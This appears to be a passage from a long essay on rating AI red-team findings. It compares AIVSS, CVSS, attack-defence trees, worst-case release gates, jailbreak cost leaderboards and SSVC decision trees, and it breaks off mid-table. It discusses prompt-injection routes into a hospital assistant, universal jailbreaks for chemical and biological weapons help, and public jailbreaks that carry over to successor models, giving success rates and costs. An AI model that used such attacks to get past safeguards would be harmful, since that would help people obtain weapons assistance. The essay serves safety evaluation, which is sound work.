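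The scores bunch together because the uplift closes most of the gap between a flaw's CVSS score and 10. With a factor sum of 7.5 and a multiplier of 0.97, it closes 73% of the gap, so two flaws one point apart in CVSS end up 0.27 apart. If an agent gets full marks on all ten factors, the formula as written gives every unmitigated finding with a demonstrated attack a score between 9.7 and 10, even if its CVSS score is zero.

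OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, which are only ordinal, and tells them to treat scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent. This advice is sound, but it leaves seven of the ten examples tied. Ranking by exact score instead would put the extortion of one executive above a city losing its water.

Half a point can move a finding into a different band, even though differences between bands are supposed to be meaningful. The assistant with the manipulated goals gets a full point for self-modification because it updates its own goals. OWASP's scoring guide gives 0.5 to an agent that can change only its own prompts or configuration, which seems to describe this assistant better. Using 0.5 lowers the score from 7.1 to 6.7 and moves the finding from High to Medium.

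AIVSS is also unclear about whether its factors describe the agent or the attack. The definitions describe the agent. If analysts follow them, every finding in one agent has the same factor sum, and if the other settings match too, AIVSS ranks the findings in the same order as CVSS. In the worked examples, however, a factor scores zero if it plays no part in the attack. For instance, the compromised library gets no points for language because the attack works through code. Scoring this way lets the order change, but it requires ten more judgements for every finding.

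### The mitigation factor

One judgement about mitigation can move any finding out of Critical. No score can exceed 10 before the mitigation adjustment, so a "partial" rating caps every finding at 8.3 and a "strong" rating caps it at 6.7. If an analyst judged the mitigations strong in all ten examples, the scores would run from 4.7 to 6.7 and every finding would be Medium. A release gate at 7.0 would let all of them through.

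The score for misuse of code-generation tools would fall from 9.9 to 6.6. That is below its CVSS score of 9.4, although OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor".

Analysts are supposed to assume weak mitigation unless they can show otherwise. To count as strong, a mitigation must be validated and work consistently under real conditions. OWASP set the minimum at 0.67 because it believes that no protection removes all the risk from an agent, and it calls the number provisional until organisations report how well their mitigations work. But the same one-third reduction applies to every finding, even though a filter that stops 99% of attacks may be good enough for an agent that books meeting rooms and far from adequate for one that controls a water supply.

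The formula can also count the same protection twice. If the water agent needed human approval for every action, its autonomy score would drop from 1 to 0 and its AIVSS score from 9.2 to 8.9. An analyst who also classed the approval step as strong mitigation would get 5.9.

### A familiar equation

AIVSS has the same structure as the environmental score in CVSS version 2. Both add a share of the gap between a starting score and 10, then multiply the total by a scaling factor. Only the limits differ. The share can reach 1 in AIVSS but only 0.5 in NIST's *CVSS v2.0 Equations*, and the scaling factor cannot go below 0.67 in AIVSS but can fall to zero in CVSS version 2.

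AIVSS also has no term for how common a flaw is, so rarity can't lower a severe finding's score as it could for the hospital's infusion pumps under CVSS version 2.

Version 2's uplift calculation, however, took into account loss of life and physical damage, while the AIVSS factors cover only the agent's capabilities. Suppose an agent with the same design and the same flaw controlled the sprinklers on a golf course. An attack that shut them all down would cause a total loss of availability, just like the attack on the city's water, and would also score 9.2.

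### From scores to a release decision

AIVSS rates individual findings. For the verdict on the whole system, OWASP proposes that a committee of security, privacy, compliance and engineering staff use the scores and its own judgement to classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk. The classification determines how much testing the agent needs and whether a release committee or a senior governance board must approve it. OWASP is also working on decision trees to accompany the scores.

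A company has to repeat the assessment whenever a change might affect the agent's risk, which could be very often. Westcott counted 555 stable releases of OpenAI's coding agent Codex between January and mid-July 2026. If only 3% of them changed something important, a company would have had to rescore each vulnerability at least 15 times. Westcott also thinks only developers know their agents well enough to use AIVSS, although the customers who deploy an agent decide much of what it can access.

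Westcott's article presents monitoring running software as the better approach, and Westcott's employer sells a product that does this. The article also overstates one limitation of AIVSS when it says that scoring must start from a published vulnerability record. OWASP's own examples are hypothetical attacks that its analysts scored from a description, and a red team could score an unpublished finding the same way.

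### Can existing metrics tell attacks apart?

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) examined whether unmodified security metrics can distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types. The types included jailbreaks, prompt injection (planting instructions that the model then follows), model theft and training-data poisoning.

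The researchers scored every attack with CVSS, DREAD, SSVC and the OWASP Risk Rating, an older method for web applications. Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) rated each attack separately. The researchers then averaged and rounded the ratings and reviewed the reasoning. For DREAD and OWASP, which use numbers, they measured how far the ratings spread around their mean. For CVSS and SSVC, which use categories, they measured how evenly the ratings fell across the possible answers.

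Mansour Bahar and Wazan found that ratings varied little from one attack to the next. Metrics with a fixed set of answers, such as those in CVSS, were the worst at distinguishing attacks, and more general metrics were somewhat better. The researchers concluded that language models need their own, more flexible metrics.

This result is plausible for CVSS because most attacks on a hosted chatbot arrive over the internet and need no special privileges, so several metrics get the same value almost every time. But low variation doesn't prove that a metric is wrong, because the attacks may be about equally severe. Checking that would require an independent ranking, such as the one CVSS experts made for ordinary vulnerabilities in the NIST study. Averaging three ratings also tends to pull scores towards the middle, which would reduce variation under any metric.

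The AI raters were probably a weak point too. Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested them on nine known software vulnerabilities and considered the results close to the published ratings. The raters matched every CVSS rating for seven of the nine vulnerabilities, but every SSVC rating for only one. They may also have seen the published CVSS ratings in training, which would not help them rate new attacks.

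### Scoring a whole attack path

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, respond that CVSS can distinguish attacks if analysts score the whole route to a harmful goal. In their earlier study of the hospital assistant, they multiplied likelihood by impact. Here they analyse the same assistant with attack-defence trees, which show the steps an attacker could take and the defences against each step.

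Each attack step gets an exploitability score from the CVSS version 3.1 equation, usually with ratings borrowed from a similar published vulnerability. As in the earlier study, the easiest route sets the score when the attacker has a choice. When the attacker must complete several steps, the hardest one sets it. Impact is added only once, at the final goal, because adding it at every step would count the same harm repeatedly.

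To change a patient's treatment through prompt injection, for example, an attacker must first control what the model reads. There are five ways to do it:

| Route | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Infect a user's computer | 3.89 |
| Hijack a user's account | 2.84 |
| Misuse one's own account | 2.84 |
| Intercept a web session | 2.22 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 |

The easiest route and the next step, injecting the instructions, both score 3.89, so the path has an exploitability of 3.89. A total loss of integrity adds an impact of 3.60, and the sum rounds up to 7.5.

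This method is useful for deciding which defence to buy. Protecting any one of the other four routes leaves the overall score at 7.5, because the attacker can still infect a computer. If the hospital installs malware detection and ties sessions to approved devices, that route's score drops to 1.62. The easiest route then scores 2.84, and the overall score falls to 6.5.

The rule for consecutive steps also prevents people from making an attack look negligible by splitting it into many stages, as they can when they multiply probabilities. But it makes multi-step attacks look easier than they are. Four independent steps that each work half the time all succeed in only one of 16 attempts on average, but the rule treats the sequence as no harder than a single step.

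Another rule can make a system look safer when the attacker gains an extra route. The final step counts as highly complex if at least half of the routes leading to it are highly complex. Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative to treat a tie as high complexity, but in CVSS high complexity lowers the score. In one of their illustrations, an easy route scores 2.8 and a hard one scores 1.6. The tie makes the final step highly complex, and the overall score is 5.7. Without the hard route, the final step would not count as highly complex and the score would be 6.4. A team could therefore lower its score by listing additional hard routes.

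The scores don't distinguish between the goals, either. Changing a patient's treatment counts as a total loss of integrity, leaking health records as a total loss of confidentiality, and blocking access to records as a total loss of availability. All three have an impact of 3.60, so equally easy attacks get the same score, and none can exceed 7.5.

In the prompt-injection example, the scores vary between routes mostly because of conventional attacks such as infecting a computer. Direct injection by a user and indirect injection through an outside source both score 3.89. Scoring routes may therefore help a hospital protect the system around its model, but it is much less useful for judging which of two jailbreaks is worse.

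### Shared vocabulary, missing harms

The reasons for building on CVSS are mostly practical. Security teams already know the severity bands, and their software and repair deadlines depend on them. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose CVSS over DREAD partly because it let them reuse ratings from real vulnerabilities. AI developers also find the model attractive. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks in November 2026.

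AIVSS uses the CVSS severity bands, but OWASP cautions that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, so the shared labels can mislead. If a company must fix every Critical flaw within a week, that deadline would apply to three of the ten examples under CVSS and seven under AIVSS.

A deeper problem is that confidentiality, integrity and availability don't cover harmful content. A chatbot can explain how to make a weapon without exposing private data, altering records or going offline. Mansour Bahar and Wazan make the same point about jailbreaks, which can manipulate a model's behaviour without causing a data breach or an outage.

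Suppose two analysts score findings A to D with the CVSS version 3.1 equation. Both treat all four as internet attacks that need no privileges or help from another user, and both rate attack complexity as high for the weapons help and low for the others. The stricter analyst finds no loss in A, C or D, while the more generous one treats every forbidden answer as a total loss of integrity.

| Finding | Strict reading | Forbidden answers count as lost integrity |
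|---|---|---|
| A: expert-level weapons help | 0 | 5.9 |
| B: private-data leak | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| C: biased hiring advice | 0 | 7.5 |
| D: insulting replies | 0 | 7.5 |

Under the strict reading, the weapons help is rated as harmless as an insult, and under the generous one it scores lower than an insult because it is harder to obtain. The analyst could lower D to 5.3 by calling the insults a partial loss of integrity, but that would mean rating how harmful the words are, which CVSS gives no guidance on.

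AIVSS has the same problem because it adds points for the system's properties, not for what the system told anyone. If A and D both start from zero, each scores 1.9 on a simple chatbot with a factor sum of 2 and 9.7 on an agent with the maximum sum.

CVSS-style formulas also barely account for attacks that work only some of the time. OWASP recognises that flaws in agents may not be exploitable on every attempt, and calls for a shift from exploitability to probability. Yet AIVSS has no term for a success rate, and unpredictable behaviour raises the score through only one of the ten factors.

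The success rate has to go into the rating for attack complexity, which is either low or high. The weapons help works once in 500 attempts, which is a lot of work for someone typing but very little for a script. Rating its complexity as low instead of high would raise its score under the generous reading from 5.9 to 7.5. Once the rating is high, greater rarity can't reduce the score further. This keeps severe findings from disappearing, but a developer who made the weapons help a thousand times rarer would get the same score.

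## What happens when the worst finding decides?

Under a worst-case rule, the single worst finding sets the verdict:

system score = the highest severity among all findings

Suppose a developer holds back any model with a severity-5 finding. Among findings A to D, only the expert-level weapons help (A) has that rating, so the developer would hold back the model even without B, C and D. Once the team fixes A, the model's score drops to 4, the severity of the private-data leak (B), and the model passes.

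This rule works only if "worst" means most severe. If the developer instead uses the highest product of severity, prevalence and exploitability, the worst finding is the biased hiring advice (C), with a score of 60, and the weapons help again has no effect on the verdict.

The rule's main appeal is that good behaviour elsewhere cannot offset a severe failure. Because it uses only the order of the ratings, it also avoids the renumbering problem that sums and products have. And it matches how attacks work, because an attacker needs only one route that the defender has not blocked.

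### The verdict depends on how long the team searches

A team can apply the rule only to failures it has seen. The earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives the chance that the weapons help (p = 0.2%) turns up in n attempts:

| Attempts | Chance of seeing the weapons help at least once |
|---|---|
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 2,000 | 98% |

A team that makes 100 attempts will probably miss the failure, and the developer will release a model that 1,000 attempts would probably have blocked. Searching less is the easiest way to game the rule. Cutting a week from the test schedule is enough, and nobody has to defend an odd weight or argue a rating down. The rule also penalises developers who test thoroughly, since they are more likely to find a reason to hold their model.

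The verdict also depends on who searches. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives figures for the company's public red-teaming contest in November 2026. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and recorded 157,308 breaks, but only 1,179 of them broke anything. A developer who hired one participant at random and applied a worst-case rule to the results would have had about a 74% chance of a clean report. Some of those who broke nothing may have sent only a few messages, but a small internal team's testing can be similarly limited.

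The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often untrue in real tests. 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by the AI-ranking company Arena of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each one five times on every model. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. They complied at least once in five runs for 28.8% of requests, compared with the 56% that the formula predicts.

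Part of that gap comes from averaging over models with very different rates, but the gap also appears within a single model. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash went from 44.2% in one run to 68.3% over five, while the formula predicts 95%. This is probably because a model complies with some requests almost every time and with others almost never, so repeating a request adds less than the formula predicts.

This means the variety of a red team's attempts can matter more than their number. Suppose the 0.2% rate for weapons help comes from one wording in 500 that always works. A team could repeat any of the other wordings 1,000 times without seeing a failure, but it would be certain to see one if it tried all 500 once.

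### False alarms

Longer tests also produce more false alarms. Red teams usually have an AI judge label the answers, and a judge with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 100 of 10,000 harmless answers. Under a literal worst-case rule, one flag is enough to block the release of a perfectly safe model. With this judge, the chance of at least one false flag reaches 95% after 300 harmless answers.

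If 20 of the 10,000 answers do contain weapons help and the judge catches them all, the team gets about 120 flags, and five out of six are false. A person can check 120 answers in a day or two, so it makes sense to have the judge flag possible findings and people confirm them.

Real judges make both kinds of error. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares the automated judging in a test by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, with human labels on 600 answers. The automated system wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not successful jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. At those rates, it would wrongly flag about 230 of the 10,000 answers above, correctly flag about 15 and miss about 5 real cases.

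The human labels needed correcting too. Without knowing either verdict, reviewers rechecked the 84 answers where people and the automated system had disagreed. They changed 18 of the labels, and two of the ten supposed false alarms turned out to be real jailbreaks. A single relabelled answer can reverse the verdict under a worst-case rule, while a correction like this would hardly change a weighted sum.

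Errors in severity ratings have the same effect. If a team has 50 mild findings and each has a 2% chance of mistakenly getting the top rating, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The verdict depends on the highest rating, which is also the one most likely to be too high.

### One severe finding or fifty

A worst-case rule gives the same verdict to a model with one severity-5 finding and a model with fifty. Fixing 49 of the fifty doesn't change the verdict, which is awkward for the developer if the last fix will take months.

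Promptfoo tries to fix this by adding 0.5 to the system score for each further Critical finding and 0.25 for each further High one. If the highest finding scores 9.0, one more Critical finding raises the system score to 9.5, and two raise it to 10, the maximum for an individual finding. If the system score is also capped at 10, a system with fifty Critical findings gets the same score as one with three.

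The repair does not change the score for findings A to D, because Promptfoo's formula puts all four in the Medium band and none of them adds a surcharge. The system gets A's score of 5.9 and passes the example gate at 7.0. Fifty separate findings identical to A would also give 5.9.

A team could count findings by the harm they do instead of by their final score. Finding A would then be Critical, and fifty findings like it would give 5.9 + 49 × 0.5 = 30.4 on a scale that ends at 10. Ten such findings would be enough to exceed the maximum. This reading protects better against severe failures, but it makes the verdict depend on what counts as a separate finding. A developer who records fifty rewordings of one attack as a single finding gets 5.9 and passes.

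### Nearly every model would fail

The best evidence against a literal worst-case rule comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which reports finding universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. These attacks extracted forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) dates the report to 18 December 2025 and says the institute tested more than 30 frontier models.

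Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that basic jailbreak attempts worked on leading chatbots in the UK AI Security Institute's May 2024 tests. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

More recent models can also be broken. In Gray Swan's November contest, the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed in 0.3% of attempts, and the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, failed in 11.4%. In Gray Swan's private benchmarks of jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons, a single attempt on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of succeeding for chemical requests and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chances were 5.7% and 6.2%.

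If the verdict is "hold" whenever someone has obtained a severe forbidden answer, developers could release almost nothing. A rule that always returns the same verdict also gives them no reason to improve their safeguards. Holding every model is a coherent position, but a developer who takes it doesn't need a red team to reach the verdict.

A successful jailbreak is also weaker evidence of danger than it may seem. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it. The severity of a single jailbreak therefore needs its own scale.

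### From "can it be broken?" to "what does breaking it cost?"

The usual answer is to measure how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known attack. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a newly developed attack. A test that records only whether a model can be broken would give both models the same result, although the second took about 40 times as long to break.

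The effort can vary just as much within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Between recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the improvements mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, and much less to models becoming more capable.

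A developer could turn this into a release gate, for example by holding back any model whose biological safeguards an expert team can break in under five hours. The first of the institute's two models would fail and the second would pass. Such a gate also removes much of the incentive to search less, because a team that gives up after one hour has shown only that a break takes more than an hour, which doesn't meet a five-hour requirement.

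Attack time depends on the tester, though, and Davies calls it a "pretty rough" metric. The 10-minute result depended on the tester already knowing a public attack, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the second one. A developer could still get a better result by hiring slower testers.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI measures the cost in dollars, using the same set of attacks on every model. Its leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026, covers requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. The researchers combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 candidate attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

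FAR.AI calls an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in an area. To save money, the team first tried every attack on eight requests per area and kept it for that area if it worked on at least half. The team then tried the remaining attacks on 24 further requests and ran the full set only for those that worked on half of them. These early rounds should discard few good attacks, since one that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first round.

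The main results for the four flagship models are these:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

A verdict based only on finding one severe failure would be the same for Grok and Gemini, even though Gemini cost nearly five times as much to break. Expertise made a large difference for both models. On Grok, about 6% of random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the attacks the expert chose.

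Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology, while the older Grok 4.3 had ten among the expert-chosen attacks. But Grok 4.5 was at least as exposed as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas, so a developer that applied the gate only to biology would have seen only the improvement.

False alarms hardly matter with a 75% threshold, because an attack has to succeed on 54 of 72 requests and a 2.3% false-positive rate would add fewer than two. Missed successes are a bigger problem. If the automated system missed 23.6% of successes for every attack, an attack that really worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and fall short. In biology the miss rate was 33%, so even an attack that worked every time would score only 67%. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because Grok 4.3's ten biological jailbreaks reached the threshold. Still, some of the zeros in biology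 may be due to judging errors. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted, but argue that the errors don't affect the comparison between models.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. Version 1.0 requires a model to have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the listed kinds reliably produces usable help in the five areas. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several developers already use in their products.

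This keeps the strictness of a worst-case rule, since a single reliable jailbreak is enough to fail. But it limits the rule to a defined set of attacks and requires reliable success, so a jailbreak that works once by chance doesn't count. If a developer also has to run a fixed number of attacks, it can't pass by testing less.

A pass is much less informative than a fail. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The test left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, though a determined attacker would have no reason to avoid them. They include the technique that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February.

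### How firm are the dollar figures?

FAR.AI's cost estimates for the same model and area differ widely. For cyberattack requests to Grok 4.5, the announcement gives $24, the average spending per jailbreak found. A second estimate, $206, is what one attacker would pay to find a single jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable. This estimate does not count near-identical attacks as fully separate successes. If the attacker skips the quick first round and tests every candidate in full, the cost rises to $954.

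The choice of estimate changes which area looks weakest. On one estimate, cyber is the cheapest area in which to break Grok, at $24. On another, it costs $206, which makes it the most expensive of the four areas in which FAR.AI broke the model.

With fixed thresholds, a safeguard's label can depend on how the cost of breaking it is estimated. FAR.AI labels safeguards Weak if they cost less than $500 to break, Moderate from $500 to $5,000, and Strong above that. Gemini's cyber safeguards cost $581 to break if the attacker screens candidates first and about $6,200 if not, so the same model can be rated Moderate or Strong. A real attacker would presumably screen, so the lower figure is the better basis for a gate.

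The ranking is much less sensitive to the assumptions. When Timm and colleagues varied them one at a time, Grok stayed the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and the other two models cost more than both. The dollar figures are therefore good evidence about which model is harder to break, but poor evidence that a model has crossed an absolute threshold.

The figure of over $14,000 is a statistical lower bound for cases where FAR.AI found nothing. A larger search that also found nothing would raise the bound. It applies only to an attacker who searches the same way with the same tools.

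A developer also has to decide what cost is high enough. $14,000 might deter a curious teenager, but it is a small sum for an organised group planning a chemical attack. The answer also depends on the harm, since a $58 jailbreak that only produces insults would hardly justify holding a release. FAR.AI's price doesn't distinguish between harms within an area, because every request counts equally. The researchers also chose realistic requests over the most extreme ones.

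Attackers can also switch models. FAR.AI argues that they will do so when one refuses, so safety across the industry depends heavily on the weakest model they can reach. This supports a common minimum standard for all developers. But it also gives each developer an excuse, because a company with a $278 model can point out that a $58 one is already available. The excuse fails if the new model is more capable, or if the weaker one later gets better safeguards.

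Finally, once somebody posts a working jailbreak, the next person may need almost no effort to use it, however hard it was to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. A pre-release measurement of the effort an attack takes therefore holds only as long as the developer keeps up with repairs. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

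## What happens when severity comes first, in tiers or decision trees?

A lexicographic rule compares findings on the most important dimension first and uses the next one only to break ties. Dictionaries order words this way, putting "azure" before "baby" because of the first letter, whatever letters follow. With severity first, the order of the four findings is A, B, C, D, whatever their success rates. The weapons help (A) would still come first even if it worked once in a million attempts and the insulting replies (D) turned up in every conversation.

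The same rule can compare whole systems. A team compares the number of severity-5 findings in each system, then the number of severity-4 findings if the first counts are equal, and so on down the scale. A system with fifty severity-5 findings therefore ranks worse than a system with one, whereas a worst-case rule would rate them the same.

To get a verdict, a team attaches a decision to each tier. For example, a developer might hold the release for any severity-5 finding, add conditions for severity 4, and release with a repair date for anything milder. Given findings A to D, the developer would hold the release because of A.

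### No exchange between tiers

Unlike a weighted sum, a lexicographic rule never lets extra prevalence make up for lower severity.

With only a few levels, large enough weights can still produce the same order. For ratings from 1 to 5, one such formula is

score = (25 × severity) + (5 × prevalence) + exploitability

One step of severity adds 25 points, while the other two ratings together can change the score by at most 24. A scores 132, B 113, C 100 and D 55. Severity has 81% of the total weight here, prevalence 16% and exploitability 3%.

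Weights also work for counts if the counts have a limit. If no system has more than 99 findings at any level, a finding can weigh 100 times as much as one a level below. This fails at 100 findings, because 100 severity-4 findings weigh as much as one severity-5 finding.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no single score can rank results by severity first and success rate second when both are continuous. Suppose such a score existed, and severity and success rate could each take any value from 0 to 1. At each severity, the lowest and highest success rates would get different scores, with an interval between them, and the intervals for different severities couldn't overlap. Every interval contains a fraction of whole numbers, so each severity would have its own fraction. But there are more values between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the score can't exist. A team that measures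 finely and wants strict priority for severity has to report severity separately, as the two-part codes in the US military's safety standard do.

### What strict priority costs

One doubtful finding in the top tier outweighs any number of serious ones below it. Suppose a chemist thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that A's answers would help someone build a weapon, and the same model has 200 confirmed ways of leaking private data. If the team keeps A in the top tier, the rule puts it ahead of all 200 leaks.

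Strict priority may also keep a team working on the most severe failures indefinitely. If the team compares versions of a model by their rate of severity-5 failures, a version that cuts A's success rate from 0.20% to 0.19% ranks above one that eliminates B, C and D. Nobody can show that a language model's rate of such failures is exactly zero, so the team might never get to the private-data leak.

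Systems in everyday use relax the severity-first rule. Some set a rate below which the worst harms count as rare enough to accept, and others move a severe failure down a tier if it is unlikely.

### SSVC ends in an action

SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), the decision-tree system from Carnegie Mellon, replaces the score with a series of questions that ends in an action. Spring and colleagues accept that some numbers, such as a child's temperature of 40.5°C, translate directly into decisions. But they argue that numbers are more useful when people have data and agree on how to measure, and that vulnerability management has neither yet. They want a separate tree for each group of users, with a documented reason wherever two trees differ.

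The US cybersecurity agency has its own version. The guide that CISA (2022) published asks four things about a flaw:

- whether attackers are exploiting it (no evidence, a public demonstration, or active attacks)
- whether they can automate the attack
- whether it gives them partial or total control
- how much it threatens essential functions and public well-being (low, medium or high)

The answers lead to Track, Track*, Attend or Act, which range from routine updating to repair as soon as possible.

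Severity doesn't have strict priority in this tree, but the answer about harm can change the verdict. For example, attackers may already be exploiting a flaw that gives them total control but be unable to automate the attack. The verdict is then Track if the threat to essential functions and well-being is low, Attend if it is medium and Act if it is high.

The guide also handles rarity sensibly. An exploit that offers only a low chance of total control counts as partial, but "low" means that the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. A's 0.2% success rate wouldn't qualify as low, because a script can easily make 500 attempts. It might qualify if the developer limited each user to a few attempts a month and could stop people from opening new accounts.

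### One vulnerability through the 2026 tree

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that requires US federal agencies to set repair deadlines with a simpler decision tree. Agencies must start following these deadlines by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that vets cloud services for the government, set the same date for its matching rules.

The tree has four yes-or-no questions. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon's vulnerability coordination centre, gives all 16 outcomes. "Listed" means the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and "exposed" means untrusted outsiders can reach the affected machine over a public network.

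| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed, not exposed | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| Not listed, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Listed, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
| Listed, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and investigation | 3 days and investigation |

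The investigation is a check for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

One of the first flaws to go through the tree was CVE-2026-10520, in a gateway product called Ivanti Sentry. SecurityWeek's *Ivanti Sentry Exploitation Attempts Hitting Honeypots* reports that an attacker could run commands remotely with the highest privileges, without logging in. This gives the attacker total control of the machine. CISA's 2022 guide says that a command-injection flaw that needs no login is likely to be automatable. CISA added CVE-2026-10520 to its catalogue on 11 June, so agencies had three days to repair it and also had to investigate.

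For an exposed machine, the deadline was already three days, so CISA's listing of the flaw added only the investigation. For a machine that outsiders couldn't reach, the listing cut the deadline from 60 days to three. According to the table, then, exposure set the deadline only until CISA listed the flaw. Verma and Hindman (2026), in *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE*, nevertheless use this flaw to argue that exposure sets the deadline. Their employer, Securin, sells software that tracks exposure.

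Their point about chains of flaws is stronger. The tree rates one flaw at a time, but an attacker may use a flaw on an exposed server to get in and another on an internal machine to take over the network. Rated alone, the internal flaw could wait until the next major upgrade. A red team can face the same problem with minor leaks. Leaked names of an agent's tools, for example, helped Microsoft's testers carry out much worse attacks.

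A red team couldn't use either tree unchanged. Before release, nobody outside has attacked the model, so the question about exploitation would usually get the mildest answer for every finding, and in the 2022 tree that answer never leads to Act. SSVC also separates suppliers, who write a fix, from deployers, who install it. A company that hosts its own chatbot does both. Mansour Bahar and Wazan treated language models as suppliers when they applied SSVC to attacks, and cautioned that SSVC may work less well where the roles overlap.

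### Do raters give the same answers?

SSVC's designers tested how well analysts agreed before they released the system. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes a pilot in which six analysts rated nine vulnerabilities, once as a supplier and once as a deployer. Everyone had the same information. After answering alone, the analysts met to discuss their differences and could change their answers. Fleiss' kappa measures their agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance.

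| Rating | Kappa |
|---|---|
| State of exploitation | 0.81 |
| Technical impact | 0.68 |
| Exposure of the system | 0.48 |
| Value of the supplier's portfolio | 0.26 |
| Impact on the organisation's mission | 0.15 |
| Impact on safety | 0.12 |
| Final action as supplier | 0.23 |
| Final action as deployer | 0.30 |

The analysts agreed most on whether anyone was exploiting the flaw and least on how much harm it could do to people. A rule that puts severity first therefore depends most on the answer people give least consistently. The designers responded by moving exploitation to the start of the tree, partly because it is easier to verify.

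The low figures make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. Kappa counts a small difference as a complete disagreement, and the supplier actions that analysts chose never differed by more than one step out of a possible three. But five of the six analysts had designed the system, so other analysts might agree less. The team made about ten changes after the pilot, including dropping the portfolio question, but didn't repeat the test.

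The pilot also shows how a question about safety can change priorities. One of the nine flaws let an attacker make an insulin pump deliver a dose. Its CVSS score was 5.3, well below the 8.8 of a flaw in a business-finance application, but SSVC assigned the pump flaw a faster response.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared CVSS and SSVC on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities from 2024 and found that they agreed no better than chance. This doesn't show which one is wrong, since they measure different things, and the researchers had to divide the CVSS scale into four equal parts to match SSVC's four actions. The SSVC results also depended heavily on the answer about mission and well-being, which varies between organisations. More than half of the 600 vulnerabilities fell into the top three actions when the researchers rated it high for all of them,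 but fewer than 60 did when they rated it medium.

Language models may be able to help with the factual questions. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested models on SSVC's questions, and Gemini got an F1 score of 0.79 out of 1 on exploitation. F1 penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

### Action Priority in the car industry

Action Priority, the set of tables that replaced the car industry's Risk Priority Number, gives severity the most influence, then occurrence, then detection. Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a software company's help page, reproduces the full table. It often reverses the order that multiplication gives:

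| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Old product | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
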